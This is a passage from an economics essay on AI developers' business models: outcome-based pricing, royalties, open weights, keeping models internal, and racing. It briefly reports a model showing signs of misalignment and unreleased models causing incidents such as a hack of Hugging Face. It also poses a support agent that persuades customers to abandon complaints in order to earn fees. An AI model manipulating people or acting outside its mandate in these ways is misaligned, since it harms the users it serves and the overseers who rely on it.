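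The table applies that price to 100 conversations, assuming the AI resolves 60 of them, each resolution saves the customer $5, and each attempt costs the developer 10 cents.

| | 20 cents per attempt | 99 cents per resolution |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's revenue | $20.00 | $59.40 |
| Developer's profit | $10.00 | $49.40 |
| Customer's net gain | $280.00 | $240.60 |
| Developer's share of the total gain | 3% | 17% |
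| Extra revenue if the AI resolves 70 instead of 60 | None | $9.90 |

Charging for results directly rewards the developer for reliability, because the developer bears the cost of failed attempts. But it doesn't protect the developer from competition. A rival with the same costs and success rate could profit at any price above 17 cents per resolution, so the 17 percent share would last only while good competitors were scarce.

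The contract also has to define success. A developer paid for every closed conversation could earn money from an agent that persuades people to give up on a complaint. Zendesk, another software company, uses a language model to check within 72 hours whether its AI resolved each conversation. TNW points out that success is much harder to define for long tasks that require judgement. Even a good definition would cover only what the paying customer wants, so the fee gives the developer no extra reason to prevent harm to outsiders.

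Friar has also suggested taking a share of customers' discoveries. On The OpenAI Podcast, she gave the example of a company that uses OpenAI's technology to discover a drug and pays OpenAI a portion of the sales, according to *OpenAI's finance chief just dropped some hints*. A 1 percent royalty on a drug with $2 billion in annual sales would bring in $20 million a year, however little computing the discovery took. Patents protect drugs unusually well, so the AI developer would benefit from its customer's stronger protection.

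After reports that OpenAI would claim part of its users' discoveries, Kevin Weil of OpenAI said that any such deal would be a special agreement with a large organisation and was "not something we're doing today" (The Decoder's *OpenAI clarifies it won't claim ownership of user discoveries*). Competition would limit royalties, since a drug company could choose an equally good model whose developer asked for none. The developer and the drug company would also have to agree, years after the research, on how much of a drug's success was due to the AI.

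Many discoveries are hard to charge for. In October 2026, OpenAI released three results in mathematics, computer science and physics and asked outside experts to organise groups to understand them (OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*). Anyone who reads a proof can use it, which makes it the kind of information Arrow had in mind. OpenAI may gain reputation and staff, but most of the results' value will go to others.

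### Changes of course on open weights

Meta and several Chinese developers changed their policies on open weights during 2026. In spring, Alibaba and Z.ai released new models only as paid services. According to ChinaTalk, they needed revenue because Chinese developers can raise far less money from investors than American ones. But on 13 August, Alibaba published the weights of one of its flagship Max models for the first time and DeepSeek released the official version of its open V4 Pro, according to *China’s AI Giants Embrace Open Weights, Putting Pressure on Closed-Source Rivals* (Lv, 2026).

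*Life After Llama* reports that Meta had published the weights of its Llama models since 2023 but kept Muse Spark's weights closed. On 5 August 2026, Meta launched Muse Spark 1.2, also closed, and offered a discount to customers who let it train on their prompts and the model's answers (Futurum Group's *Meta Reopens Its Models*). Five days later, Meta published the weights of a smaller family of models, Muse Glimmer, and said it would publish Muse Spark 1.2's weights too.

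Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI and that America needs open models to compete with China's. Nolan adds that Meta also had a commercial reason, since its recent models had fallen short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's.

A developer that earns little from selling access has less to lose by opening its weights. Suppose opening a model halves the profit from selling access but adds $150 million to the developer's cloud or advertising business. A follower that earns $200 million from access loses $100 million of it, for a net gain of $50 million. A leader that earns $5 billion would lose $2.5 billion, so it keeps the weights closed. By this reasoning, American leaders could become more willing to open their models if competition eliminated most of their profit from selling access.

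A developer that publishes a model's weights can still sell access to the model. Moonshot can keep charging for access to Kimi K3 after other companies start hosting it, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. Moonshot lacks the chips to serve everyone who might want the model, so it couldn't have served some of the users it gives up. Wide adoption can also improve later models. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) describes a cycle in which adoption of Chinese open models leads to improvements, which lead to more adoption. Developers had built more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models by March 2026.

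Publishing a model's weights is permanent, which is a drawback for safety. If researchers find a dangerous ability a month after release, the developer can publish a safer version, but it can't delete the copies people already have. Users can also retrain a model to remove its safeguards. But publication lets researchers anywhere study the weights without the developer's permission, and it lets a hospital keep using the exact version it tested. The weights alone don't reveal the training data or methods, which limits what researchers can learn from them.

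### Keeping the best model inside

In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it was using an unreleased model, Model 2, "heavily" for coding, agent work and producing data. The model seemed more powerful than Anthropic's best public model, but the company had no plans to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). A developer can profit from such a model without selling it, because faster research and better training data improve the products the developer does sell.

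Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported in November that people at both companies were debating whether to keep all future frontier models internal. Some proposed giving outsiders access only through products for business, science and mathematics. This would be an extreme form of Teece's advice, since customers would buy finished work and rivals would have no general-purpose model to copy.

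A developer can use a model internally and sell access to it at the same time. The theory that developers will keep their models to themselves because they capture too little value by selling them is therefore incomplete. Low profits from sales explain withholding a model only if releasing it also has a downside for the developer.

| $ billion | Profit from sales | Profit lost to imitators | Expected cost of misuse | Value of the chips in internal use | Net gain from release |
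|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Weaker capture | 1.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1.5 |
| More dangerous model | 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 | −2 |
| Shortage of chips | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 | −1 |

The developer withholds the model in the last three cases, each time for a different reason. An outsider who saw only the decision could not tell which reason applied.

Most of the public evidence from 2026 points to danger as the reason for holding models back. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed Astra's release because it couldn't rule out critical cybersecurity abilities, and that Altman also said the model showed signs of misalignment. When OpenAI announced the broad release, it restricted only the most dangerous abilities, which makes sense for a company worried about misuse but not for one withholding a model because sales were unprofitable.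 Model 2 may have a more ordinary explanation, since Anthropic said it regularly trains exploratory versions it never intends to release.

The employees' fears also count against the theory. Some told Mills they were afraid executives would choose profits over safety, which implies that they expect release to be the profitable choice. OpenAI also doesn't seem to be giving up on selling AI, since it has reportedly told its staff to focus on raising short-term revenue (PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants Workers Focused on Revenue Growth Ahead of IPO* (2026)).

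A shortage of computing power could matter more. Friar reports that OpenAI had 0.2 gigawatts of computing capacity in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025, while its annualized revenue in those years reached $2 billion, $6 billion and more than $20 billion. That is roughly $10 billion a year per gigawatt, and Friar believes more capacity would have brought faster growth. Chips that a developer uses for its own research can't earn that revenue. But a shortage also raises the price customers will pay, so it doesn't always favour internal use.

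Governments can also influence how models are released. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) describes investors and executives asking for clear rules instead of case-by-case government decisions about who gets access to frontier models.

Keeping a model internal protects the public from malicious customers but not from the model itself. Mills reports that unreleased models caused some of the industry's most shocking safety incidents, including a hack of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. An Anthropic spokesperson told her, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Outsiders would also know less about what the developer could do, and that secrecy encourages racing.

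Weak capture could become a stronger motive for withholding models if open-weight models pushed prices close to cost while AI made internal research much more productive. If a developer with spare chips still withheld a model that independent testers considered safe to sell, that would be good evidence of this motive.

### Publishing every finding at once

Gan's racing model includes the opposite of internal use, where every developer publishes its capability findings immediately. None could then get ahead, and all would slow to the pace that maximises their joint profit.

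The table shows why for three developers, using Gan's baseline numbers. One developer is considering extra research that would bring its own arrival forward by a month if it kept its findings secret. V is again the hazard that a month's delay by all three would remove.

| | Developer's gain from the extra research | Hazard it adds | Value of V at which developers stop speeding up |
|---|---|---|---|
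| Secret findings | 2.75% | V / 3 | 8.25% |
| Secret findings, but arriving early doesn't help to win | 0.25% | V / 3 | 0.75% |
| Immediate publication | 0.083% | V / 3 | 0.25% |

If developers publish their capability research, they all arrive together, so the research no longer improves any one developer's chance of winning the prize. Its effect is also spread over all three developers, so they arrive only a third of a month earlier, and the benefit of earlier profits falls from 0.25 to 0.083 percent. The extra hazard is unchanged, so each developer now stops adding research at the point that is best for all three. In Gan's calibration, capability research would fall to 0.06 percent of computing power, the same as under a common rule.

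The result doesn't depend on how much the developers learn from each other. If sharing made their research twice as productive, they would do half as much and arrive when they would have anyway. But the model leaves out the cost of research. If developers had to pay for it, each would have a reason to leave the work to the others, which would slow them further and might leave less money for safety.

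Actual open releases fall far short of this ideal. They arrive late, and the delay gives developers some reason to keep racing. If a developer published each finding three months after using it, its chance of winning against two otherwise equal rivals would be about 38 percent instead of 33, and with a year's delay it would be 55 percent. Even when developers publish weights, they also keep much of their research private, so a rival can run the finished model without learning how to train a better one.

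The shared frontier that Gan describes would require the leading companies to publish too. At present, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally keep their best models closed, while developers behind them publish weights. The leaders can therefore learn from the followers' models while sharing little in return.

Publication would also reach foreign developers, whom Gan leaves out of the model. If American companies published everything and Chinese companies kept some findings secret, the Chinese companies could use both sets of findings and pull ahead. Restricting the findings to American companies would prevent this only if no findings leaked. The only danger in the model is that developers lose control of their AI. Criminals could also use published findings to build harmful systems, and that risk could grow even as the companies slowed down.
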